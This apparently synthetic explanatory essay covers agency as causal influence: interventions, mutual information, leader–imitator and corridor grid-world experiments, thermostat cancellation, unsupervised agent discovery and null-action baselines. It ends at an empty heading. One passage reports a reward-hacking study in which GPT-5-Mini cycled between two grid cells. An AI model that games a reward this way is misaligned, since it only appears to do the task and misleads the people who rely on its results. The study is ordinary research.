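# Agency as causal influence: how an agent's actions shape what it observes, and how grid-world experiments detect it

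## What does it mean for an agent to shape what it observes?

Agency as causal influence is the idea that a system is an agent to the extent that its actions change the environment it then observes. A thermostat that switches on a boiler and later registers a warmer room has a little agency in this sense, while a weather station that only logs the temperature has none. A weathercock is a less obvious case because it moves. It turns whenever the wind turns, but the wind would have turned the same way without it. This is called tracking, because the weathercock's behaviour matches changes in the environment without causing them. Telling tracking from influence is harder than these examples suggest.

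The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense of the word in which agency is nearly everywhere, since any two things in a causal relation change each other. The usual philosophical sense is much narrower and covers only intentional actions. Agency as influence lies somewhere between the two. It requires no beliefs or intentions, but the system must observe changes that it caused, which a stone that breaks a window does not do.

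### The loop of action and observation

An agent and its environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment returning an observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines this exchange with very few assumptions. An interface is a finite set of possible actions and a finite set of possible observations, each with at least two members. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent is any function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment is any function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation.

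The two definitions are symmetric, so swapping the labels turns every agent into an environment. They also include agents with no influence at all, such as the weathercock. How much an agent affects what it observes is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on the environment as much as on the agent.

An observation may include only part of the environment's state. A card player sees their own hand and the table, while the state also includes the other players' cards and the order of the deck. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Turning the boiler on below 19 degrees and off otherwise is a complete policy, and so is choosing by coin flip.

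Most of the experiments on influence take place in grid worlds, which are simulated worlds made of cells where an agent acts in discrete steps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares the layout to a chess board. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down unless a wall blocks it. In one of the paper's worlds, when the agent steps onto a cell containing a box, the box slides one cell further in the same direction if that cell is empty. At the next step, the agent sees the box in a new place because it pushed the box there.

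### Interventions and mutual information

An agent's influence is the difference between what happens after its action and what would have happened after another action. Making this precise requires the concept of an intervention, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Wilkins and Stathis (2023) explain it with a drug trial in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*. A doctor either gives a patient a new drug (T = 1) or does not (T = 0), and normally decides partly by the patient's age and health. If doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, treated patients may well die more often than untreated ones even though the drug helps. The intervention do(T = 1) removes this distortion by having the doctor give the drug regardless of the patient's condition.

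We can apply the same operation to an agent's action. The notation do(A = a) means setting the action to a regardless of what the agent has observed. The agent's policy doesn't choose the action at that step, but the rest of the world runs as before. An action influences the next observation if the probabilities of that observation differ between do(A = left) and do(A = right).

Suppose an agent drags a block across a slippery floor, and in one step out of ten the block slides the opposite way. The block goes right with probability 0.9 under do(A = right) and 0.1 under do(A = left), a difference of 0.8. The difference would be 1 if the block never slipped and 0 with no contact.

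Mutual information puts dependence on another scale. It comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, and it gives the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Each term compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. If the agent on the slippery floor chooses its direction by a fair coin, each of the two matching pairs (both left, both right) has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair has probability 0.05, whereas independence would give all four 0.25. The sum is then 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. It would be one bit with a perfect grip and zero with no contact. The formula is symmetric in X and Y, so observing the block's move gives exactly as much information about the agent's move as observing the agent's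 move gives about the block's.

### Agency as a matter of degree

The thesis is that agency comes in degrees and grows with the difference a system's actions make to its environment. In a recent version, *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) defines agency as a system's capacity to causally influence its observations through its actions, and treats it as specific to a channel of observation. The test system, a small neural network, receives a signal with four channels. Its action adds to only one of them, so it has agency over that channel and none over the other three.

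Ye also proposes a continuous measure, agency gain. Two otherwise identical models predict the next observation, but only one receives the system's action as input. Agency gain is the squared error of the model without the action minus that of the model with it. Because an action can help predict something it does not cause, Ye also replaces the action input with zero to see whether the second model's error jumps. A jump confirms that the model relied on the action, but not that the action affected the world.

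*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a paper on AI policy, also grades agency by its effects. It describes variation in the causal impact, "and hence agency", of different systems. It sorts impact into levels from "observation only" to "comprehensive", and a system that can only observe scores zero in every environment. The scale also counts how consequential the environment is for human life. An agent with limited control over physical objects gets the same score as one with intermediate control that works through human intermediaries. This is sensible for a regulator, but it combines how much difference an agent makes with how much that difference matters. An agent can have total control over a block in a corridor even if the block matters to nobody.

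*Active Inference* (2026) measures degrees of agency by empowerment, the most information an agent could send through its actions into its own later observations. By contrast, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) builds on a definition with four conditions, and a system that fails any one of them has no agency.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has its oldest root in physiology. Studies of reflexes usually ask what movement a given stimulus produces. As Hoffmann (2018) recounts in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) reversed this question in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* and asked what the nervous system does with the stimulation that a movement itself produces. They named this self-caused input reafference. Input from any other source is exafference. In von Holst's example, a person who shakes a branch receives reafference from receptors in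 the skin and joints, but the same receptors produce exafference when the person only rests a hand on the branch while the wind shakes it.

Wilkins and Stathis recount one of the early experiments, in which a fly sits inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotates, the fly turns its body to compensate. When the cylinder stands still and the fly turns of its own accord, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but the fly makes no compensating turn. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, effectively swapping its eyes, and the fly overcompensated for its own movements and began to spin. Some mechanism in the fly had been correcting for the visual input its movements would cause, and with the eyes swapped, the correction had the wrong sign.

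Physiologists wanted to know how an animal tells the two kinds of input apart. The thesis about agency depends only on the distinction itself, because a system can affect what it observes without being able to recognise that it does.

By the 1990s, definitions of artificial agents included the loop between action and observation. Franklin and Graesser described an agent as a system that acts on its environment so as to affect what it senses in the future. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote them in a survey of such definitions in *Defining Agency* (2009), then call for a more exact one. One of their requirements is interactional asymmetry, meaning that an agent must be a source of activity in its environment, while a passive system only undergoes what outside forces do to it.

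Barandiaran and colleagues consider two ways to express this in causal terms and reject both. The first identifies the agent as the party that supplies the energy for the interaction. A gliding bird is a counterexample, because the wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. The second is statistical influence, which looks for changes in the system that reliably precede changes in the environment. They object that such measures typically assume stable statistics and weak non-linearity. They also describe two people in the air below a cliff, one of whom dived while the other fell, and the physics is nearly the same for both except for a split second at the edge.

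Their own answer is modulation. The agent's state, S, and the environment's state, E, each change as a function of both, so the relation is symmetrical up to this point. A further equation, Δp = H(S), makes it asymmetrical, but only for a limited time. During that time, the agent's state changes p, which represents some of the conditions under which the agent and environment interact. The diver's legs do this at the cliff edge when they take the diver from solid ground into free fall.

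Barandiaran and colleagues present modulation as weaker and less problematic than causation. Their examples are better evidence against inferring causes from a single stretch of data than against influence itself. If someone held the diver's legs still at the crucial moment, the diver would stay on the cliff, whereas a person who had already lost their footing would fall anyway. An intervention can therefore distinguish the two cases, which a record of the descent cannot do. The same test works for the bird, since tilting its wing differently would take it somewhere else.

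MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a group of AI researchers, represent influence as an arrow in a causal diagram. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to turn on his sprinkler, and an arrow runs from that decision to the greenness of his grass. Influence is a matter of degree, so a language model that only its developers use has less than one that serves millions of people. They treat influence as one of eight dimensions of agency and rank it below adaptation, which is roughly doing things because of their consequences.

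### Three agents in a corridor

In a small example, an agent sees a block in a corridor. At each step, the agent and the block each move one cell left or right, and the agent observes which way the block went. Three versions of this world differ only in what decides the moves.

The pusher flips a fair coin to choose its direction, and the block moves with it in the same step. In the follower's world, the block moves by coin flip, and the agent copies it one step later. In the forecaster's world, a light points left or right at random before each step. The forecaster sees the light and moves that way, and the light also drives the block, so both move the same way at once. The experimenter records the moves of the agent and the block but not the light. The light is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other.

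| Agent | What decides its move | What decides the block's move | Effect on the block if someone reverses the agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | A coin flip | The agent's move in the same step | The block reverses too |
| Follower | The block's previous move | A coin flip | None |
| Forecaster | The light | The light | None |

By construction, the pusher has complete influence over the block's move, and the follower and the forecaster have none. All three change their own position, so if the observation included the agent's own cell, each would influence that part of it. A figure for influence therefore means little unless we specify what is being influenced. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about Mr Jones, who has no agency over the grass once his sprinkler breaks but may still be free to walk around the garden.

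A grid world makes the example easy to study because its states can be listed. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) describes the state of a simple grid world using only the agent's two coordinates. In a corridor of 250 cells, the agent and the block have 250 × 250 = 62,500 possible arrangements, and a program can go through every one.

The experimenter can also rewind a run. They save the state before a step, along with the coin flips still to come, let the step happen, then restore the saved state and replay the step with the opposite action. Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed that statistics might distinguish someone who dives from someone who falls, given a large sample of nearly identical events. Such samples are rare outside simulations, but a grid world provides events that are identical except for the action.

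The experimenter also knows the true answer, having written the rule that moves the block. Studies of other questions about agents can have the same advantage. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent sees the whole grid, so standard algorithms can work out the best policy, and the experimenters can compare the agent's moves with it. Leike and colleagues chose grids partly because their simplicity limits confounding factors, but the forecaster's world deliberately adds one.

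Researchers still use grid worlds with current systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the worlds of Leike and colleagues as text to language models. In one of them, GPT-5-Mini only moved back and forth between two cells after step 36, which is easy to see on a plot of the cells it visited. But grid worlds cover a narrow range of problems. As *GriddlyJS* (2022) points out, a grid cannot directly represent continuous states, which much of robotics depends on. Leike and colleagues treat their worlds as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, while passing proves much less about its safety. Similarly, if a measure of influence credits the forecaster with moving the block, it is wrong in a world with only two moving parts and a lamp, and there is little reason to trust it in a harder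 one.

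## Why can watching an agent not settle whether it influences or tracks?

An experimenter who only watches the corridor ends up with two lists, the agent's moves and the block's. Six steps from each of the three worlds could look like this, with L for left and R for right:

| World | Agent's moves | Block's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | R R L L L R | R R L L L R |
| Follower | L R R L L L | R R L L L R |
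| Forecaster | R R L L L R | R R L L L R |

The timing of the moves shows that the follower is copying the block. Its move matches the block's move in the same step only half the time, as expected by chance, but always matches the block's move from the step before. A cause cannot come after its effect, so the agent did not cause the moves it matches. Directed information, a measure that splits the information two sequences share according to which comes first, relies on the same fact.

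Timing is less reliable when the agent moves first. Suppose the light comes on and moves the block one step later, and the forecaster responds to the light at once. The block then repeats the forecaster's move a step later every time, even though the forecaster has no influence on it. A falling barometer likewise precedes a storm without causing it.

In the original version, an observer cannot tell the pusher from the forecaster by watching. In both worlds the agent and the block make the same move in the same step, and the moves are a series of fair coin flips. Any particular record of n steps therefore has the same probability, (1/2)ⁿ, in both. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data, which here is exactly one. An observer who starts at even odds is still at even odds after a million steps. Mutual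 information doesn't distinguish the worlds either, since it is one bit per step in both. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) point out in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* that a common input can make mutual information positive.

Recording the light would rule out a pusher that flips its own coin, because such an agent would often disagree with the light. But it would not rule out an agent that watches the light and then pushes the block, since light, agent and block would still agree at every step. To tell this agent from a forecaster, the observer needs steps on which the agent and the light disagree. If a forecaster misread the light one time in ten, they would disagree on those steps, and the block would go with the light. If the forecaster never misread it, the experimenter would have to create the disagreement.

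### A leader and an imitator

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) built a very similar problem into a grid world called *mimic*, one of six case studies in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One agent, the leader, picks its direction at random. The other, the imitator, copies the leader's choice within the same step, except 10% of the time, when it takes a random action. The analyst has to find out which agent is the leader.

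The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times and estimated how often each pair of moves occurs. With B for blue's move and R for red's, there are two ways to write the probability of a pair:

P(B, R) = P(B) · P(R | B)

P(B, R) = P(R) · P(B | R)

The first line fits the hypothesis that blue leads, because blue moves by its own rule and red responds. The second fits the hypothesis that red leads. But both lines are true of any two variables, so the two hypotheses give every pair of moves the same probability. The analysts started with a probability of 0.5 that blue leads. It stayed at 0.5 when both agents went left, and also when red went left and blue went right. More runs would not have changed it, because the result follows from the algebra alone.

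They then forced the red agent to go left and watched blue. Forcing cuts red off from whatever normally decides its move, so the term for red's move drops out of both lines. If blue leads, only P(B) remains, and blue goes left half the time regardless of red. If red leads, what remains is P(B | R = left), and blue goes left whenever it imitates successfully. The published results imply a success rate of about 0.89, which gives these probabilities:

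| Hypothesis | Both go left, nobody forced | Blue goes left after red is forced left |
|---|---|---|
| Blue leads | 0.5 × 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Red leads | 0.5 × 0.89 | 0.89 |

The hypotheses make the same predictions in the first column but different ones in the second. If blue goes left after the forced move, the probability that blue leads falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89), or about 0.36. If blue goes right, it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11), or about 0.82. Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823.

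The rate of 0.89 is slightly odd. An imitator that picks randomly between two directions in 10% of its steps still matches by luck in half of those steps, so it should succeed 95% of the time. The two results should then be about 0.34 and 0.91. The argument works at either rate.

One match is weak evidence that red leads, because if blue leads and ignores red, it will still go the same way half the time. Repeated matches are stronger evidence. If the analyst forces red five times and blue matches every time, the odds that red leads are (0.89 / 0.5)⁵, or about 18 to 1.

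However, the analysis allows only two hypotheses. If a hidden light might be driving both agents, forcing red is not enough, because blue would go left half the time whether the light were driving it or blue were the leader. The analyst would also have to force blue and see whether red follows.

In the corridor, forcing the agent's moves is enough to separate the pusher from the forecaster, because only the pusher's block follows the agent when it is forced. The experimenter flips a coin at each step to choose the agent's direction, and the forecaster's block matches the coin only half the time. One mismatch rules out the pusher, while ten matches in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 for a forecaster. The coin is essential because an experimenter who happened to force the agent right whenever the light pointed right would just reproduce the old record.

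LuValle and colleagues base their own measure on such coin flips. A fair coin decides whether to flip one cell of a simulated system, and the measure is the mutual information between the coin and the response. They prove that in a deterministic system with a fixed starting state and two possible responses, the measure is one bit if flipping the cell changes the response and zero if it does not. In the corridor, the measure is one bit for the pusher and zero for the forecaster.

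Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation, but only with further assumptions. Some methods can recover the whole causal structure if all effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Others look for patterns among three or more variables, such as two independent causes of a common effect. Neither kind of method can determine the direction of influence between two fair coins that always agree.

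### Influence that leaves almost no correlation

Watching can also lead to the opposite error, where an agent has a great deal of influence but the record shows almost none. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter by running the boiler hard on cold days and hardly at all on mild ones. The boiler's output then shows no relation to the room's temperature, even though the room would soon be freezing without it.

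Economists know this problem as Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation after the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with a reasonably good thermostat. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, rose between 1988 and 1997. When velocity fell, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5%, and inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman was explaining good policy, and the lesson about correlation comes from the economist Nick Rowe, whose example Durusau (2012) reproduces in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat*. A passenger watches a driver move the gas pedal up and down to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. If the passenger knew nothing about cars, they might conclude that the pedal has no effect on speed.

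We can quantify this with a fourth agent in the corridor, the regulator, which must hold the block on a marked cell. A wind displaces the block by one cell, right (+1) or left (−1), and reverses about once every 100 steps. The agent's pull also displaces the block by one cell, so the block's displacement from the mark is X = A + W, where A is the pull and W the wind. The agent observes only X, not the wind, and subtracts X from its current pull to get the next one.

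| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, W | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pull, A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Distance from the mark, X | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

When the wind turns, the block spends one step two cells off the mark before the pull reverses and brings it back. Since this happens in one step out of 100, the average of A × X is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The standard deviation of A is 1 and that of X is √(0.01 × 4) = 0.2, so their correlation is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, and the pull accounts for 1% of the variance in the block's position. The pull's correlation with the wind, which the agent never senses, is −0.98.

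When a coin sets the pull, the block ends up two cells further right under do(A = +1) than under do(A = −1), regardless of the wind. The mutual information between pull and position is 0.5 bits with the coin, compared with 0.01 bits in the passive record. If the wind turned only once in 10,000 steps, the passive correlation would fall to 0.01, but the two forced pulls would still leave the block two cells apart.

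In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) found the same pattern in simulated controllers. In the simplest of them, the controlled quantity is the sum of the controller's output and a slowly varying disturbance, and the output changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, the controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, so anyone inferring direct causal links from these correlations would connect only those two variables, which have no direct link.

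Many methods for inferring causes from records assume faithfulness, meaning that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. Kennaway rejects the usual defence of this assumption, that two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, because a control system's function is to cancel disturbances, and it keeps doing so when its parameters change. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) agree in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that such cancellation is very likely in practice, because both engineering and evolution produce control systems.

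An analyst who also measured the wind perfectly could recover the influence, because the position is the sum of the wind and the pull. But even small gaps in the measurement can hide most of the influence. Kennaway split the disturbance into a part the analyst can measure, with 90% of the variance, and a part the analyst cannot. The sum of the output and the measured disturbance then had a correlation of only 0.132 with the controlled quantity, because the unmeasured part was still much larger than the tiny errors the controller left uncorrected.

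A cause can also disappear from the record without cancellation. The current through a capacitor depends on how fast the voltage across it is changing, so when a power supply sets the voltage, the voltage causes the current. Kennaway shows that the two nevertheless have zero correlation over a long run if the voltage stays within bounds. Mutual information can detect the link if the readings are close enough together, but if the voltage varies at random and the readings are too far apart, the mutual information disappears too.

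Interventions can reveal a regulator's influence, but the experimenter has to choose the right variable and the right moment. If someone knocks the block off its mark, the regulator pulls it back a step later. Kennaway describes this as a way to detect control systems, since a variable that stays put when something should move it is probably being controlled. LuValle and colleagues warn that a corrective mechanism may erase a disturbance, and that this is not evidence against agency. The regulator's influence is visible when the experimenter sets the pull directly and reads the block's position in the same step. One step later, the regulator has corrected the resulting error, so the position no longer shows the influence.

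Forcing a single variable can also fail to reveal its influence if a second pathway compensates. In an example from Mazaheri and colleagues, gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, and the two effects cancel, so suppressing A changes B but not C. If the experimenter fixes B with a second intervention and then suppresses A, C changes. Their proof that such combined interventions recover the causal structure assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, so it does not cover the regulator.

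LuValle and colleagues describe a harder case, which is easy to set up in the corridor. At each step, a hidden coin flip determines whether the block moves in the agent's direction or the opposite one. The block then goes right half the time under both do(A = right) and do(A = left), so even a randomised experiment shows no difference between the two actions. But if an experimenter rewinds a step and replays it with the same coin result and the opposite action, the block always moves the other way.

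### Searching for agents in unlabelled data

In all these examples the experimenter knows which moving part is the agent. In Zarncke's project *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, first written up in July 2025, a program has to work out which groups of variables are agents. Its input is a table of numbers recorded from a simulation, with no labels to show which variables belong together. Zarncke tested it on simulations of several simple controllers in a shared environment.

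The test for an agent is whether the group has a Markov blanket, a boundary that carries all the influence between inside and outside. It requires four sets of variables: sensory (S), active (A), internal (I) and external (E). For a thermostat, S is the temperature reading, A is the switch that controls the boiler, I might be a timer inside the casing, and E is the room and the weather. The reading and the switch form the blanket. The weather can affect the timer only through the reading, and the timer can affect the room only through the switch. Zarncke writes the condition as follows, with a prime for the next time step:

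P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) · P(E′ | I, S, A)

Once we know the present state of the thermostat, the next state of the room should tell us nothing more about the next state of the timer. If a cold draught got into the casing and slowed the timer directly, the equation would fail. Every real boundary leaks a little, so the program tolerates a small amount of leftover mutual information, ε. It works in five steps:

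1. Select the variables that show enough activity.
2. Sort them into N clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test each cluster for a Markov blanket, within the tolerance ε.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Label the variables of each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and all others as external.

Zarncke reports several failures. Agents that share resources or otherwise interact quickly merge into one, because they are no longer independent of each other as a strict blanket requires. Variables that seldom change get the wrong labels unless the recording is long, and Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes. Agents that do exactly the same thing also count as one. For example, separate solar panels that respond to the sun in the same way form a single cluster that passes the blanket test.

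The panels have the same causal structure as the forecaster and its block, since one signal drives several things that do not affect each other. For the panels, that signal is sunlight, which is at least recorded in the data. Zarncke warns that if a common cause is missing from the data, the program can draw the boundaries in the wrong place and overlook important agents.

Better clustering would not solve the corridor problem, because the pusher and the forecaster produce any given record with the same probability, and a program that receives only the record must treat them alike. Zarncke notes that interventions could determine the causal structure, and that people do something similar when they prod a thing to see if it evades them. He leaves interventions outside the scope of the work.

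A Markov blanket is also too common to identify agents by itself. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Beck and Ramstead (2025), presents another algorithm that finds blankets without labels. The algorithm allows the boundary to move over time and is meant to pick out physical objects of any kind. In *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the idea to product design, the blanket is the surface of a cup.

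According to Zarncke's post, the method cannot yet discover agents in real-world data. The Foresight Institute's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2026) lists broader aims for the project, such as giving regulators tools to detect agents without relying on the designers' claims, but it gives no results.

*Artificial Empathy*, by Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), describes a related experiment. Two of the three had reviewed Zarncke's post. The three researchers trained one agent to collect food in a 15 × 15 grid world and another to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started from the food collector's networks and watched the second agent without access to its actions, while a decoy moved at random. The system then played the edge game itself. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched, so it had learned from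 that agent rather than from the decoy.

Kuhn and colleagues tested only one decoy, in a small world that the system could observe completely. Their experiment also addresses a different question from the corridor example. The system predicts each new state of the grid on the assumption that an agent's action helped cause it. That assumption is correct for the pusher but wrong for the forecaster, and the system cannot check it.

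## What should an agent's actions be compared with?

We need to know what would have happened otherwise to say what an action changed. Outside a simulation, we can only estimate this from other cases, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that episodes with a different action may also differ in their starting states, goals, noise or opponents. In a grid world, the experimenter can return to the same moment and change only the action.

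### Branching a run

Déletang and colleagues built a simulator that does this. They write each new state of the world as a function of the previous state, the agent's action and a random seed, which is the number that determines all of a program's random draws:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

Here w is the state of the world, a is the action and ω is the seed. Similar functions give the observation, the agent's memory and its next action. Once the seed is fixed, the whole run is deterministic. The experimenter can rewind it to any step and get the same continuation again, or change one thing and follow a new branch. A test for influence then goes as follows:

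1. Save the state of the world, the agent's memory and the random number generator.
2. Make one copy for each action the agent could take.
3. Force a different action in each copy, overriding the agent's policy.
4. Run all the copies forward with the same random numbers.
5. Compare what the agent observes in each copy, then repeat from other saved states.

In the corridor, every saved state has two branches, do(A = left) and do(A = right). The pusher's block goes left in one branch and right in the other. In the follower's world, the coin that moves the block lands the same way in both branches, and in the forecaster's world, the light points the same way in both. In these two worlds, the block therefore makes the same move whichever action we force the agent to take.

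An experimenter who can't rewind can instead choose the agent's moves by coin flip. The block then moves in the same direction as the pusher every time, but in the same direction as the follower or the forecaster only half the time, so this version needs more steps to rule out lucky matches. The follower also stops matching the block's previous move, because the coin now picks the follower's direction.

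Two branches with the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. Suppose the follower draws a random number before each move to decide whether to make a mistake, and the block goes right if its own number is above 0.5. The generator's next two numbers are 0.2 and 0.7. In the normal run, the follower uses 0.2 and the block uses 0.7, so the block goes right. If we force the follower's move, the follower draws nothing, so the block gets 0.2 and goes left. The block has changed direction even though the follower has no influence on it.

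This is a familiar problem in disease modelling, as Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain. Once one run uses a random number that the other doesn't, all the later numbers can end up serving different purposes, and a simulated vaccine can appear to increase disease. The noise in a comparison between outcomes X and Y follows from a standard formula:

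var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

If both runs use the same random numbers for the same decisions, X and Y rise and fall together, so their covariance is large and their difference has little noise. Klein and colleagues achieve this by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, whose starting point at each time step depends only on the seed and the step. In some applications, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. In the corridor, the agent, the block and the light would each have a separate stream.

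Even with perfectly matched luck, the result of a replay can depend on how the programmer wrote the randomness. On the slippery floor, the block goes right with probability 0.9 if the agent goes right and 0.1 if the agent goes left. A program could produce these probabilities from a random number u between 0 and 1 in two ways:

- **Slip rule:** the block moves against the agent if u is below 0.1, and with the agent otherwise.
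- **Threshold rule:** the block goes right if u is below 0.9 when the agent goes right, or below 0.1 when the agent goes left.

If we replay a step with the same u and the opposite action, the block always reverses under the slip rule. Under the threshold rule, it reverses only if u lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the time. The two programs therefore differ in what the block would have done under the other action, but no experiment could tell them apart without rewinding.

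*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the range of answers given by all causal models consistent with the known probabilities. It also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from data. Without added assumptions, the range can run from 0 to 1, which makes it useless. One such assumption is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay.

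For the slippery floor, the range without such assumptions is 80% to 100%. The average effect, a difference of 0.8 between the two actions, is the same under both rules, so it is safer to report. But it can be zero even when the agent has influence, as it is when a hidden coin decides whether the block moves with the agent or against it. A block that ignored the agent and followed its own coin would move with the same probabilities, but replaying the episode with the same coin flip and the other action would never reverse its movement.

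### Doing nothing as the standard

An agent with two actions has only one alternative to whatever it does. With five actions there are four alternatives, and the effect of an action depends on which one we compare it with. Wilkins and Stathis always use the null action, which is the action of doing nothing, written ∅. They define the effect of action a as:

δ(a) = E[X′(a)] − E[X′(∅)]

E stands for the average, and X′(a) is the next observation if the agent takes action a. Suppose the agents in the corridor can stay put, and the pusher's block stays put when the pusher does. Then going right has an effect of +1 cell on the pusher's block, and going left has an effect of −1. Both have an effect of zero on the other two blocks.

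Wilkins and Stathis illustrate the definition with an agent that either steps forward (A = 1) or does nothing (A = 0). The cell ahead is either free (Z = 1) or occupied (Z = 0), and the agent's position changes from Y to Y′ = A × Z + Y. If the cell is free 70% of the time, the average effect of stepping forward is 0.7 cells, a distance the agent never moves. Wilkins and Stathis therefore focus on the effect given the current observation, which is one cell if the cell ahead is free and zero if it is occupied.

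They also train a neural network to estimate these effects from experience. The network takes an observation and an action and predicts how the observation will change. At each step it makes one prediction for the action the agent took and another for the null action. The null prediction estimates what the environment does by itself, and the difference between the two predictions estimates what the agent caused. Training adjusts the network until the sum of these two estimates matches the change that occurred.

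That sum is the first prediction, so training only teaches the network to predict the total change after each action. The separation comes from the subtraction, so it depends on how well the network can predict the result of doing nothing. To learn this, the network needs enough examples of the agent doing nothing in similar situations.

One test used Cartpole, a simulation of a cart with a pole balanced on top. The agent can push the cart left or right or apply no force, and observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network correctly attributed the effect of gravity to the environment. Wilkins and Stathis contrast this with an earlier walking robot that learned to predict the results of its movements on flat ground. Its model treated the constant pull of gravity as part of the effect of those movements, so it would fail to keep the robot stable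 on Mars.

In the Atari game Freeway, the agent is a chicken crossing a road, and it observes the screen as an image. The null action is to stand still. The network separated the chicken's movement from the cars' without any information about which pixels belonged to the chicken. In a third test, the agent stood on a rotating platform and could turn its own view. When the two turned in opposite directions, the view changed very little, but the network still estimated both rotations. The same kind of cancellation hides a thermostat's influence. The platform's colour helped the network by indicating which way the platform would turn next.

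The method measures an action's effect only on the next observation. In Cartpole, a push changes the cart's velocity at once but its position only a step later, so the estimated effect on position is zero. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following the action with a series of null actions to measure later effects, but leave this for future work.

They also assume that what the environment does by itself is the same whichever action the agent takes, and that the effect of an action does not change over time. Finally, they assume that every action has some chance of occurring in every situation, and that no hidden factor affects both the action and the next observation.

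The forecaster violates at least one of these conditions. If the observation leaves out the light, the light is a hidden common cause. If the observation includes the light, the agent's action still always matches it, so the network cannot learn which of them moves the block. Random moves and random pauses would solve both problems.

There is also an objection to the null action itself. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning*, argue that doing nothing can have effects too. If an enemy is approaching and the agent stands still, its inaction costs it a life. They compare each action with the most common outcome across all available actions instead:

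effect of a = change after a − most common change over all actions

This extends the approach in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, by Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, which identifies the parts of a future observation that an agent controls.

Suppose an agent on open floor can stay or step in any of four directions, and an enemy is about to enter its cell. The two standards give different results:

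| Action | Change in lives | Effect compared with doing nothing | Effect compared with the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Step in any direction | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Wilkins and Stathis reply that the lost life is a real change but that the environment caused it. By their definition, an agent that takes the null action has no causal effect on its next observation. They stipulate this rather than argue for it, so someone who thinks a lifeguard can cause a swimmer to drown by standing still has no reason to accept it.

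The alternative also has a problem, because it depends on which actions the programmer lists. If we add four buttons that do nothing, five of the nine actions lose a life. Losing a life becomes the most common outcome, and the last column changes to match the one before it. In the corridor with a stay action, the pusher's three actions have three different outcomes, so none is the most common.

However, under both standards, staying leaves the agent one life worse off than stepping away. Each standard subtracts the same amount from every action in a given situation, so the differences between actions stay the same. We only need to know whether an agent's actions lead to different results to tell whether it has any influence. The choice of standard matters when we want to credit or blame a particular action.

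### Baselines over many steps

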